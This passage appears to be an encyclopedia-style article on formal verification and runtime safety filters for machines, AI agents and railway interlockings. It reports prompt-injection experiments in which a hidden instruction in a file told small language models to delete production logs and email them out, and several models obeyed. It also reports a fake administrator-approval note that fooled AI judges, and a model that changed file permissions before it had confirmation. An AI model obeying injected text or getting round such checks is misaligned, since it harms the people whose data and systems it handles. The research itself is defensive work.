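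Even a finite set of inputs can be far too large to check. Melo and colleagues note that a network with an input of L bits has 2ᴸ possible inputs, so an input of 1,000 bits, or about 125 letters, gives more than 10³⁰⁰ cases. They suggest 2⁸⁰ cases as an example of a tractable scale, but a computer checking a billion cases a second would need about 38 million years to check them all.

A system that always halts can also still behave badly, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. An agent limited to 100 steps can delete a database in its first step. Melo and colleagues add that a filter like the judge could equally make a system always produce harmful output.

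They also propose subtracting a growing time penalty from the system's reward, so that continuing eventually loses the system more reward than it can gain. Unlike the counter, this works only if the system maximises that reward, which is again an assumption about learned behaviour.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that requiring a system to halt only shifts the difficulty of verifying it. Checking one fixed, finite system is decidable, but in the worst case it is at least as hard as reachability checking. Checking a property across all possible finite systems is undecidable, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. This matters if an AI rewrites itself, because it may become a system nobody has checked. The paper also proves that no algorithm can decide for every system whether its next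 self-modification will preserve a given safety property. It concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee.

Despite that worst case, engineers successfully run reachability checks on real designs, and the result about all finite systems does not affect a cart with 12 reachable states. The conclusion about self-modification goes further than the proof supports. The proof shows that no single algorithm works for all self-modifying systems, but it does not rule out proving something about a particular one. If an agent can rewrite everything except its step counter and its power switch, a proof about the counter and the switch still holds after every rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted changes avoids the theorem, though it somewhat limits the system's ability to improve itself.

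If the agent can also change the counter, the warning is justified. The system then has to stop after each change and wait for a new check. If it keeps running, it acts without any guarantee until the check is finished.

### Stopping distance

A moving machine cannot stop in a single step. If it travels at speed v, its brakes engage after a delay t, and it then slows at a rate a, it stops after travelling vt + v²/(2a), which takes t + v/a. For the cart at 2 m/s, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1.5 m/s², this gives 0.6 + 1.33 = 1.93 m and 1.63 seconds. On a wet floor or with a heavy load, the deceleration may drop to 1.0 m/s².

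| Speed | Braking at 1.5 m/s² | Braking at 1.0 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.63 m in 0.97 s | 0.8 m in 1.3 s |
| 2 m/s | 1.93 m in 1.63 s | 2.6 m in 2.3 s |

On the wet floor, the cart misses the 1.7-second deadline proved with the ranking function. The proof is valid, but it assumes stronger braking than the cart has on that floor. The designer should use the weakest braking found in tests and set the deadline at 2.3 seconds or more. If the trigger is a lost link, the watchdog's 0.5-second wait adds another metre of travel, for a total of 3.6 m. A fire door without a lock would have to give more than 2.3 seconds' warning before it closed.

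Halving the speed reduces the stopping distance on the wet floor from 2.6 m to 0.8 m, because the braking part of that distance grows with the square of the speed. A lower speed limit near the door may therefore be cheaper than better brakes.

### Hybrid systems

A *hybrid automaton* combines discrete states, called modes, with quantities that change continuously. The cart's speed is constant in its driving mode and falls in its braking mode. In *Safety Verification and Failure Analysis of Goal-Based Hybrid Control Systems*, Braman (2009) translated control programs for a rover and for a proposed balloon mission to Saturn's moon Titan into hybrid automata so that software could search them for unsafe states.

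Whether an algorithm can always decide reachability depends on how the quantities may change.

| Type of automaton | How the quantities may change | Is reachability decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Timed | All advance at the same constant rate | Yes |
| Initialised rectangular | Each rate stays within a fixed range, and a quantity resets whenever its range changes | Yes |
| O-minimal, described by polynomials | Along curves, but every change of mode resets all quantities | Yes |
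| Stopwatch | Clocks can pause and later continue from the same value | No |
| Linear hybrid | Linear inequalities limit the rates, and quantities can carry over between modes | No |

The decidable types limit what a system can carry over from one mode to the next. The cart fits none of them, because it enters the braking mode at the speed it had while driving. Its stopping distance is still easy to calculate, because it brakes only once and a formula describes its motion.

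For more complicated systems, engineers usually compute an over-approximation of the reachable states. For example, a checker that handles only fixed ranges of rates could treat braking from 2 m/s at 1.5 m/s² as 1.33 seconds of travel at any speed from 0 to 2 m/s. This gives a total stopping distance of up to 3.27 m, far above the true value. Dividing the speed range into narrower bands brings the estimate closer to the true value.

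| Speed bands | Calculated stopping distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.27 m |
| 4 | 2.27 m |
| 20 | 2.00 m |
| Exact formula | 1.93 m |

If an obstacle is 2.1 m away, the models with one and four bands raise a false alarm, while the model with 20 bands proves that the cart stops in time. None of the models underestimates the stopping distance. If a neural network controls the machine, the calculation must also bound the network's output.

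### Knowing when it is too late

A cart 1 m from a closed door and travelling at 2 m/s has not hit anything, but it can no longer avoid the door. The specification must therefore require the cart to stay in a *control-invariant set*. From every state in such a set, the controller has an action that keeps the system in the set under any disturbance the model allows.

For the cart, the set contains every combination of speed and distance at which braking would still stop it before the door. If the cart brakes at 1.0 m/s², it may travel at 2 m/s when the door is 2.6 m away, but at only about 1.1 m/s when the door is 1 m away. Railway engineers draw this kind of limit as a braking curve. The supervisor synthesis algorithm computes the same kind of set for finite models by removing every state from which an uncontrollable event could lead to harm.

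The controller can take any action inside the set and has to brake only at the edge. If it checks its position every 0.1 seconds, it may travel 0.2 m between checks, so it must brake 0.2 m earlier. It must also allow for errors in the measured distance. Braman describes how NASA's DART spacecraft crashed into the craft it was meant to approach. DART's collision-avoidance software failed because the spacecraft's estimated position differed from its actual one.

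### Plans that include a stop

A robot that constantly chooses new routes can use the same principle by attaching a verified stop to every plan. Roboticists call this *fail-safe motion planning*. Suppose the cart travels at 2 m/s on the wet floor and makes a new plan every second:

1. The current plan consists of one second of driving followed by a stop. The planner has already verified that the whole 4.6 m is clear.
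2. While the cart drives for that second, the planner looks for a new plan that starts where the second ends. The new plan must also end in a verified stop.
3. If the planner finds one in time, the cart switches to it. Otherwise, the cart carries out the stop in the current plan.

By induction, the cart always has a verified way to stop, even if the planner crashes or finds no route, as long as separate software carries out the stop. The guarantee depends only on the check, so a learned planner can propose the routes.

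The planner also has to allow for everything that people nearby might do. The cart takes 3.3 seconds to drive for one second and then stop, and someone walking at 1.5 m/s can cover about 5 m in that time. The cart therefore needs about 9.6 m of space to be sure of stopping before that person can reach it, or about 5.3 m if it is driving at 1 m/s. Someone can still walk into the cart after it has stopped, and no plan for the cart can prevent that.

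The stop also has to end in a safe state. Spacecraft often respond to faults with *safing*, a fixed sequence of commands that puts the craft into a safe configuration until mission control decides what to do. Braman notes that a craft landing on Mars cannot wait for such a decision. The cart must not stop in the fire doorway, and on a wet floor it can no longer stop short of the doorway once it is within 2.6 m. So before the cart gets that close, the planner needs a plan that ends on the far side, with the door locked open until the cart is clear. If there is no such plan, the cart stops before the door.

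## Enforcing the specification on a learned controller or AI agent

Engineers can leave a route planner unverified if separate software checks every plan. They treat most other learned controllers the same way, putting a small conventional program between the learned part and the machine. The cart's supervisor has 12 reachable states, while a network that steers by camera may have millions of weights, and nobody can write down which command every possible image should produce.

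### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that engineers could try out new control software on a running machine without endangering it. It has four parts:

- an untrusted controller, which performs well but may contain any fault;
- a backup controller, simple enough to verify, which keeps the machine safe;
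- a monitor, which measures the machine's state;
- a switching rule, which decides whose commands reach the machine.

The rule keeps the machine in a control-invariant set by letting the untrusted controller continue only if the backup could still recover after the worst command that controller can give before the next check.

Suppose a neural network drives a cart towards a closed door on a wet floor, where the brakes take 0.3 seconds to engage and then slow the cart by 1 m/s every second. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and the motor can accelerate the cart by at most 1 m/s every second. If the cart is moving at 1.5 m/s, it could reach 1.6 m/s by the next check and cover 0.155 m before then. It would then need 1.76 m to stop, for a total of 1.915 m. The network may therefore continue if the door is 2 m away, but at 1.9 m the backup takes over and brakes. From 1.5 m/s, the cart needs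 only 1.58 m to stop, so it stops before reaching the door.

This calculation depends on the limits of the motor the network commands, but not on the network itself. The proof also depends on the sensors and on the backup still running when the network fails, so the backup needs its own processor, or at least memory and computing time that the network cannot take. A poor backup also reduces performance, since weaker brakes force an earlier switch to the backup. Returning control to the network requires a wider margin than taking it away, or the two controllers may alternate several times a second. Aircraft engineers call this kind of arrangement run-time assurance.

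### Shields

Unlike a Simplex switch, which replaces the whole controller, a shield corrects individual actions and leaves the controller in place. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. They compute the shield in advance from a safety specification and an abstraction of the surroundings, treating the system and its surroundings as opponents in a game. The shield permits an action if the system can stay safe afterwards whatever the surroundings do. This is essentially the backward computation that produced the cart's supervisor, with the opponent's moves in place of uncontrollable events.

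The shield can be placed before or after the learner. If it comes before, it gives the learner a list of permitted actions to choose from. If it comes after, it passes on the learner's chosen action or replaces it if it isn't permitted. The second arrangement also works for a finished controller that cannot take a list as input.

A shielded learner can explore without damaging anything, as long as the abstraction is sound. But a learner that never experiences the result of a blocked action may never learn to avoid that action, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

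### Responses to a forbidden proposal

When a controller proposes something forbidden, the filter can substitute another action, refuse and ask again, or halt.

| Response | Suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute a permitted action | A machine in motion, which cannot wait | The new action may not fit the controller's plan |
| Refuse and ask again | A software agent whose surroundings stay put while it reconsiders | Extra calls, and chances to look for a way round the rule |
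| Halt | Repeated forbidden proposals, or a state with no useful permitted action | Every false alarm ends the task |

When a supervisor refuses a software agent's command, such as one to delete a file, the state of the system usually doesn't change. The cart, however, keeps moving 0.2 m every tenth of a second even if its latest command is refused, so refusing a "keep driving" command has no effect unless the supervisor applies the brake instead.

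Baheri and Wei's filter, which prompts a software agent again before halting it, can allow recoveries that an immediate halt would prevent. One of their controllers, the 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open language model Qwen2.5, tended to change file permissions before it had confirmation. When the filter blocked the change, the model went back for the confirmation, and its success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%. The 1.5-billion-parameter version, at its least random setting, began every episode with the same forbidden call, never completed the task and always halted safely.

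### What a filter can enforce

A filter for irreversible actions has to decide on each one before it takes effect. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules such a filter can enforce, using an assistant that sends email and makes payments under three rules:

- It never emails personal data to anyone who isn't on an approved list.
- It never pays any one recipient more than a fixed sum per day.
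- It sends nothing after the user revokes its access.

Ray requires the filter to be sound and transparent. A sound filter never lets a violation through, whatever the agent proposes. A transparent filter changes nothing when all the agent's proposals comply with the rule. A filter that refuses everything is sound but not transparent.

The central theorem is that a filter can meet both requirements for a rule exactly when the rule is a safety property and the filter's memory can recognise every sequence of actions that could still continue without breaking it. For such a rule, the filter tracks the sequence so far and refuses any action that would make a violation unavoidable. If the rule is not a safety property, some endless sequence breaks it even though every finite beginning of that sequence could have continued without breaking it. A transparent filter has to allow each of those beginnings,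 so it allows the entire sequence that breaks the rule.

"Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is a rule of this kind. A filter that allows a payment can't undo it if the agent never confirms, and a filter that refuses may block an agent that would have confirmed next. Giving the filter more memory does not help. A filter could enforce the rule if it could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived and then release both. Theorists call such a filter an edit automaton, and Ray proves that it can enforce strictly more rules than a filter that must decide at once. This remains true even if the filter that must decide at once can substitute actions.

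The designer can change the rule instead. "No payment without an earlier confirmation" is a safety property. So is "at most nine other actions may come between a payment and its confirmation". To enforce this second rule, the filter refuses everything except the confirmation once nine other actions have followed the payment. The confirmation may still never go out, because the agent can stop proposing actions. A filter that only refuses actions also cannot enforce a deadline in minutes, because time passes whether or not the agent acts. The surrounding software would have to send the confirmation itself, just as the cart's supervisor has to apply the brake.

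A filter that examines each payment separately can limit the size of a single payment, but a filter that enforces a daily limit must remember a running total for every recipient.

### Rules that a program can analyse

Enforcing a complicated rule one step at a time can be easy, because the filter only has to evaluate the next transition. Analysing the rule in advance is harder. One basic check is whether the rule can ever forbid anything, since a rule that can't probably contains a mistake. Ray proves that no algorithm can perform this check for every rule if rules may use two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero, as in Minsky's programs.

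Ray also defines a class of rules for which the check is decidable and needs only a polynomial amount of memory. Counters in this class only increase. Each condition compares one counter with a fixed number, never with another counter, and a rule about recipients uses only the current recipient's total. Once a total passes the largest number in any condition, its exact value no longer matters, so there are finitely many values to consider. Because the rule treats recipients separately, the analysis can follow a single recipient even if the real system pays millions of them.

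This class includes spending limits, daily quotas, "log in before access" and "send nothing after revocation". A daily quota also needs a trusted clock, because an agent that supplied its own date could start a new day whenever it reached the limit. The class excludes "never deploy more often than a human has approved", because enforcing that rule means comparing total deployments with total approvals, which requires something like Gu and Zhu's Petri net.

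### When a model judges the condition

No program can test exactly whether an email contains personal data, so a language model usually makes that judgement. It misses some violations and raises some false alarms, and a stricter threshold reduces the misses but increases the false alarms. Ray shows that, for a single decision, each rate of missed violations has a minimum false alarm rate, which no ensemble or wrapper using the same information can beat.

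The risk of missing a violation also grows with the number of attempts. If a judge misses 5% of violations and an agent makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 40%. Summing the risks over ten steps guarantees a total chance of at most 5% only if the judge misses no more than 0.5% of violations at each step.

Ray set thresholds for 23 judges with *conformal calibration*, which uses known violations to limit the average miss rate on similar new cases. The test set had 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under attack, and 35 of them described attacks. With a target of 5% misses, the procedure made every judge block everything, in large part because the sample was too small. Calibrating to that target requires at least 19 attacks, even for a judge that catches them all, and each half of the data had only about 17. The results for a 10%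 target are more informative about the judges. At that target, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

An attacker can also address the judge directly. In the text shown to the judges, Ray left the instruction unchanged but added a short note about an administrator's prior approval. The note raised miss rates by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

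When a filter refuses an agent's call, the agent changes what it does next, so the filter's effect is hard to predict. Ray ran an agent through 949 episodes with and without filters. A filter whose judge had 3 billion parameters cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate paired run of 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without this filter and 5 succeeded only with it. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, 29 attacks succeeded only without the filter and 22 only with it. Ray concludes that records of an unfiltered agent cannot establish how well a filter will work in use.

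### A risk bound from ordinary logs

Baheri and Wei bound the risk over every sequence of proposals that their filter would permit, so they don't have to predict the agent's reaction. Instead of the full transcript, the filter tracks a few yes-or-no facts, called predicates, that an engineer has chosen. Their file-system test uses four: whether the agent is in a protected directory, can write, has confirmation, and has issued a destructive call. Four predicates distinguish at most 16 states, however long the transcript becomes. The actions are types of tool call, separated by argument, such as a file path, where that matters for safety. The filter permits HALT in every state, so the agent always has a permitted action.

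Let Vₖ(s) be the highest probability of harm within k more calls that any permitted behaviour can produce from state s. It equals 1 if harm has already occurred and 0 after HALT. In every other state V₀(s) = 0, and

Vₖ(s) = max over permitted a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′.

In a simplified version of the file-system test, suppose every call fails 12% of the time and changes nothing when it fails. An agent without confirmation can give itself write access to the production files, and its next write there causes the harm.

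| Calls left | Worst-case risk with access | Worst-case risk without access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.77 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

If the filter forbids the agent from giving itself access before confirmation, every value in the last column becomes zero. Baheri and Wei prove that no controller can exceed the calculated value by remembering more of the transcript or by choosing at random, so one calculation covers every model.

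The real probabilities are unknown, so the method estimates them from logs and adds a margin. If the logs contain n outcomes of an action in a given state, the estimated probabilities may differ from the true ones by up to

β = √((2/n) · ln((2ᵐ − 2) · R/δ))

in total. Here m is the number of possible outcomes, R is the number of state-action pairs with uncertain outcomes, and 1 − δ is the chosen confidence. The recursion then takes the worst case and moves up to β/2 of probability from the best outcomes to the worst. With two outcomes, 100 such pairs, 4,000 observations and 95% confidence, β/2 is about 3.2%. An action that never led to the bad outcome in 4,000 trials therefore counts as doing so 3.2% of the time. Halving that margin takes four times as much data.

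The actions in the logs and their frequencies depend on earlier events, which would invalidate a standard confidence bound. Baheri and Wei therefore fix the number of observations, n, for each pair before looking at the logs and discard any surplus. If a pair has too few observations, the recursion allows any probabilities for the listed outcomes. The engineer must list the possible outcomes of each call. The guarantee fails if one is missing, although unnecessary entries only loosen the bound.

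To choose the filter, an algorithm starts by permitting every action in every state, then forbids one action in one state at a time until the bound meets a chosen risk budget. It prioritizes prohibitions that remove a lot of risk and would rarely affect a competent agent. Without that priority, the easiest way to reduce risk is often to confine the agent to its starting point.

### Results on a grid and in a file system

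The first test used a grid of 49 cells with known true probabilities and a forbidden block of nine cells in the middle. An agent had up to 16 moves to cross from one corner to the opposite one, and each move could slip with probability 0.16. Without a filter, the worst controller was almost certain to enter the block. With a filter built from 12,000 logged episodes and a risk budget of 0.10, the certified risk was 0.072, which was a valid bound but eight times the exact worst-case risk of 0.009. With 120,000 episodes, the certified risk for the same filter fell to 0.023. The filter also restricted the agent's movement by forbidding about half of the available actions. In 100 further trials at each of two sample sizes, the true risk never exceeded the certified risk.

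In the file-system test, the logs came from an agent that never took either of the harmful routes, so a useful filter had to block routes that did not appear in its data.

| How the filter treats the logs | Certified risk | Risk with an adversarial controller | Actions forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the estimates as exact | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids anything seen fewer than 10 times | None given | 0 | 80.2% |
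| Uses Bayesian estimates | 0 | 0 | 8.3% |
| Uses Baheri and Wei's margins | 0 | 0 | 4.2% |

The filter in the first row gave the unseen dangers a probability of zero, certified the system as safe, and failed every time. The count in the second row prevented harm by blocking most of the agent's options.

Baheri and Wei then applied their filter to language models without refitting it. In 39 of every 150 episodes, the first file the model read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out, an attack known as prompt injection. The table shows four of the seven controllers.

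| Controller | Unsafe, no filter | Unsafe, filter | Success, no filter | Success, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional script | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

None of the 1,050 filtered episodes ended in harm, which puts the average rate of harm below 0.29% at 95% confidence. The largest model obeyed the hidden instruction in 31 of its 39 attacked episodes when nothing stopped it. The filter blocked only the 39 deletions that the attack prompted, so the model's success rate did not change.

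All the language models were small by the standards of 2026, and the sandbox offered only five tools besides HALT. These results show that the filter can prevent harm without making an agent useless. A stronger model may behave in ways that none of the seven controllers did, so the case for its safety depends on the theorem and its assumptions.

### What the predicates leave out

The main assumption is that the predicates and the chosen action contain everything in the transcript that affects what happens next. Suppose files deleted from a server can be recovered unless somebody switched off its backups earlier in the task. If no predicate records the state of the backups, the filter treats recoverable and permanent deletions the same. The estimated risk is then an average over the situations in the logs, and the actual risk is much higher when an agent has switched off the backups first.

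Baheri and Wei test the Markov assumption by checking whether the next state still depends on the previous one once the current state and action are known. With the full set of predicates, the test found no dependence in any of the 15 file-system cases with enough data. When they removed the confirmation predicate, the test found dependence in 4 of 7 cases. Dependence shows that the predicates leave something out. They may still be incomplete if the test finds none, because it covers only situations in the logs and checks only one step back. If an engineer adds a predicate because of the test, the final certificate needs fresh logs.

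An engineer can allow for a small violation by declaring a tolerance η for how much the hidden history may shift the outcome probabilities. This adds at most Tη/2 to the risk, where T is the maximum number of calls. With ten calls, even η = 0.01 can add 0.05, the entire risk budget in the file-system test.

It is reasonable to assume that a file server responds to every model in the same way, but this is doubtful for a person. In the sandbox, each request for confirmation succeeded half the time. A more persuasive model might get a person's approval more often, and the certificate calculated from the old model's logs would then no longer apply.

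### Skills compiled into state machines

A filter only blocks bad steps, but a state machine can also determine the next step. Many agents work from *skills*, documents with instructions and examples for one kind of task. The agent has to infer from the text what to do at each point, and it may report a failed check without making the correction the skill requires. *HEXIS* (WorldBuilder013 and Li, 2026) translates such documents into state machines that run the agent.

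Each state performs one operation, which calls a tool, asks the model to write something, or asks the model to choose a label such as "passed" or "failed". The model receives only the instructions and data for that state. Ordinary software then follows the first transition whose condition is true. Every loop has a counter with a limit, and any failed operation leads to a fallback state that ends the run, so the machine halts after a bounded number of steps. Bounding the run in seconds would also require a time limit on each operation.

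A language model drafts the state machine, and the compiler checks the draft by reachability. For each step on a list of required steps, the checker deletes every state that performs the step and searches what remains. If the search still reaches a successful end, the checker rejects the draft because the machine might be able to skip the step. The search ignores the conditions on transitions, so the checker may reject a sound machine, but it never accepts one that can skip a listed step. The language model also writes the list. HEXIS keeps a rule only if its supporting quotation occurs in the skill document, which catches rules the model invented but not rules it overlooked.

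WorldBuilder013 and Li compared HEXIS with agents that read the same skills as text, using four benchmarks and four models. HEXIS had the higher success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, with an average advantage of 16.2 percentage points across all 16. On a set of mathematical problems, it raised the share of runs that met every formal requirement from 23–79%, depending on the model, to 92–100%. When the researchers instead gave a model the finished machine as text to follow, compliance fell by 28 points on average, so most of that gain came from enforcement. Some gains were small, such as one or two of the 51 test tasks on the data-analysis benchmark.

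The requirements concerned output formats, file delivery and tool use, and no attacker tried to mislead the agents, so the experiments measured reliability, not protection against harm. If the model labels a failed check as "passed", the machine follows the wrong transition even though it is working as designed.

O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, instead lets the model write the program that decides what happens next. A checker then has no fixed graph to search, although the designer can still restrict the tools the program may call.

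### Rule languages and products

Several languages let developers write rules for an agent without building a state machine. In AgentSpec, by Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun, each rule has a triggering event, conditions to test and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. Ray observes that papers on such systems usually report how often violations occurred in tests, but not which rules the systems could enforce in principle.

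Amazon Web Services (AWS) introduced a commercial system of this kind in December 2025. Customers can describe limits in ordinary language, and the system checks each tool call against them in milliseconds, outside the agent's own code. AWS gives the example of blocking refunds of more than $1,000. Taken literally, this rule checks each refund without regard to earlier ones, so an agent could give the same customer ten refunds of $999. Limiting the total requires a counter for each customer, which Ray's decidable class allows.

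The rules apply only to actions the filter controls. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a product in which tools carry out an action only with a signed permit for that exact action. If the permit system fails, the action does not go ahead. In the company's own tests, all 200 simulated failures led to refusal or delay, and none of 10,000 direct calls without a permit succeeded. Fatmi calls the system non-bypassable but reports coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation, which by the paper's definition means that about 7 in 10,000 attempts ran without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test program deliberately injected. At the measured speed of 7,800 actions a minute, that rate would let through about five unauthorised actions a minute.

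AWS announced a more ambitious service, Greenlight, in December 2026 and released it as a preview. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes how it works. By default, an agent cannot reach any tool or network destination. A language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls. Automated reasoning then looks for rules that conflict and for paths to resources outside the approved access. Before accepting a proposed rule, staff can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. The filter runs outside the agent, so the agent cannot change it. Millward's *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (2026) reports that the analysis also searches for combinations of permissions that together allow something unintended. This is a form of reachability question,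 and checking each permission separately would miss such combinations.

The launch claims go further than this description supports. ITWeb reports that AWS chief executive Matt Garman said Greenlight ensures agents never break their specified rules. He argued for the product by saying that an agent with a 0.1% error rate has only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. The arithmetic is roughly right if errors are independent, but a filter prevents only the mistakes that break a written rule. An agent could still book the wrong flight while staying within its permissions. The named customers, including Delta Air Lines and the mortgage software company LoanLogics, have described plans for the service but no measured results.

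In Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, Shawn Bice of AWS explains that a proof covers only the rules and the system that the customer has modelled, and calls Greenlight one tool among several. His example of a rule for an airline's agent is that it must never leave a passenger stranded. A filter can enforce part of this rule by refusing to cancel a booking until the passenger has another one. But it can't help a passenger who is stranded because a storm cancels the flight and the agent does nothing, since there is no action to refuse.

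## Use in railway signalling

A railway interlocking is a supervisor for a station or junction. It allows signals to turn green and points (the movable rails that steer a train onto one track or another) to move only when the state of the track makes this safe. The interlocking cannot stop a train whose driver passes a red signal, so a second system on board the train provides the guaranteed stop.

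### A junction as a table

Suppose a branch line joins a main line, and trains from both continue onto a joint track. Signal A controls trains on the main line, and signal B controls trains on the branch. Sensors detect trains on the points and on the joint track. The interlocking follows a table with one row of conditions for each route. A signal may turn green only if its route is locked, meaning reserved for one train, and every condition in the route's row is met.

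| Route | Points must lie | Sections that must be clear | Route that must not be locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: main line to joint track | Straight | Points, joint track | B |
| B: branch to joint track | Towards the branch | Points, joint track | A |

The last column is needed even though the points can't lie both ways at once. Suppose route A is locked and signal A is green, the train is still a kilometre away, and both sections are clear. Without the last column, a signaller could then request route B, because the first three columns of row B allow it, and the points would start to move. Signal A would turn red, but the driver might be too close to stop, and the train could derail on the moving points or run into a train from the branch. The "A" at the end of row B makes the interlocking refuse the request.

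The column matters even more for two routes that run in opposite directions over the same track. Both routes may need the points in the same position, so while the trains are far away, only the column prevents both signals from showing green.

This small junction has two route locks, two sections, two signals, and points with three positions (straight, towards the branch, and in between), which gives 192 combinations. At least one signal is green in 144 of them, and the table permits only two of those 144.

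Setting a route follows a fixed cycle, which ter Beek, Fantechi and Gnesi (2025), in *Formal Methods for Industrial Critical Systems*, outline for interlockings in general. For route A it works like this:

1. A signaller or a timetable program requests the route.
2. The interlocking checks that route B is not locked and that both sections are clear. If either check fails, it refuses.
3. It locks route A, moves the points to straight, waits for a sensor to confirm their position, and locks them there.
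4. It turns signal A green.
5. The signal returns to red as the train passes. Once the train has left the sections, the interlocking releases them, and route B becomes available.

If the signaller cancels a route while a train is approaching, the signal turns red at once, but the points stay locked until the train has had time to stop. Some interlockings have no table of fixed routes and work out the same conditions from a map of the track.

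In *Why does it fail?*, Eriksson (2026) wrote the requirement as a single logical statement that applies to any layout. A signal showing "proceed" must lead into a route that is locked, has its points correctly set, contains no train and overlaps no other locked route. He then removed one check from the logic of a small example, so that a signal no longer depended on whether the track behind the points was clear. A solver immediately found a state with a green signal and a train on that track.

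In a real interlocking, such a counterexample may list thousands or even millions of values, most of them unrelated to the fault. Eriksson's method traces the failure back through the definitions, from "the route is not safe" to "track 1 is occupied" to the input that the logic ignored. It also follows some branches that do not help explain the fault, because the program has no information about the railway's purpose.

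### Movement authority and the braking curve

The on-board system enforces a *movement authority*, which is permission to travel up to a stated point. In the European Train Control System (ETCS), a control centre works out each train's authority from the positions of the trains and the routes locked by the interlocking. On many lines it sends the authority by radio.

The on-board computer then calculates a *braking curve*, the highest speed from which the train can still stop before the authority ends. If the brakes slow the train at a rate a, the limit at distance d is √(2ad). For a train that loses 0.5 m/s every second, this gives the following limits.

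| Distance to the end of the authority | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 1,600 m | 144 km/h |
| 900 m | 108 km/h |
| 400 m | 72 km/h |
| 100 m | 36 km/h |

A real curve lies lower because it allows for the delay before the brakes take hold, for slopes, and for errors in the measured position. If the train's speed exceeds the curve, the halt condition is met and the computer applies the brakes whatever the driver does. The halt is therefore deterministic as long as the brakes and wheel grip are as good as assumed in the calculation.

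The computer also applies the emergency brake if the control centre withdraws the authority. If the train loses radio contact, it cannot get a new authority and must stop where the last one ends. Each railway can set a time limit for running without contact, after which the train brakes even if it has not reached that point. On 22 December 2019, a French high-speed train stopped automatically when its radio failed as it joined the line to Rennes.

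### Why railways suit the method

Trains have several advantages that cars in a street lack. A stopped train is usually safe, because the signalling keeps other trains away from it. A train cannot swerve, so a list of track sections describes everywhere it can go, and a sensor can report whether each section is clear or occupied. A train can only enter a section, leave it, or wait.

Some newer systems give up part of this simplicity by using *moving block* signalling, in which a train's authority ends just behind the rear of the train ahead instead of at the edge of an empty section. This lets trains run closer together, but the specification then depends on a continuously changing position that each train measures for itself. Driverless metros already use moving block, but according to *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026), the difficulty of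 computing that position exactly has so far kept the most advanced form of ETCS out of regular service.

Fire in a tunnel is the best-known exception to the rule that stopping is safe. Smoke collects around a stationary train, and passengers may have a long walk to an exit, so the usual rule is to drive out. In November 1996 a train carrying lorries caught fire in the Channel Tunnel. The crew meant to continue to the far end, but a warning light indicated a fault that could have derailed the train, and the driver stopped in the tunnel. Everyone on board survived. Two reasonable rules had conflicted, and a specification has to state in advance which one takes priority. It also has to ensure that the way out is clear, for instance by letting a train enter the tunnel only when there is room for it beyond the far end.

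### Software proved with the B method

The *B method* is a way of writing software together with a proof that it is correct. Engineers start with an abstract description of what the program must do and add detail in steps until a tool can translate it into ordinary code. At each step, a tool generates statements to prove, called *proof obligations*. Event-B, a later offshoot for modelling whole systems, also generates them at each step.

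A Paris railway was the first to use the B method on a large scale. In the late 1980s RATP, the city's public transport operator, needed to check the software of an automatic speed-protection system for a suburban line. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who created the method, helped to formalise the specification, and this work uncovered major safety problems that other checks had missed. RATP then asked for the method to be used on Line 14, its first fully automated metro line. Siemens and its predecessor also used it for the driverless shuttle at Roissy airport.

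| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | over 115,000 | 183,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Share that needed manual proof | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Manual proofs, approximately | 2,250 | 1,440 |

The shuttle's software was much larger but needed fewer manual proofs. In both projects, proofs replaced unit tests (tests of each small part on its own) for the safety-critical components. The engineers still tested how the parts worked together and how the whole system behaved. After a later project on New York's Canarsie line, the Siemens team concluded that development had cost less overall than with conventional methods.

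These proofs establish that the code matches its specification, but not that the specification keeps trains apart. This limitation mattered for Alstom's URBALIS 400, a metro control system used on more than 100 lines. The B proofs covered the software that calculates a protected zone around each train, but they could not show that the real train was always inside its zone. Engineers built another model, in Event-B, that linked the trains' true positions to the calculated ones.

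The published record probably makes formal methods look more successful than they have been. Ter Beek and colleagues know of no publication about a railway project in which formal methods substantially failed, and they suspect that such failures occurred but went unreported. They found only one cost-benefit analysis, which put the benefits at five times the cost for one communication protocol. One of the six authors works for CLEARSY, the company that develops the main B tool.

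### Checking interlockings

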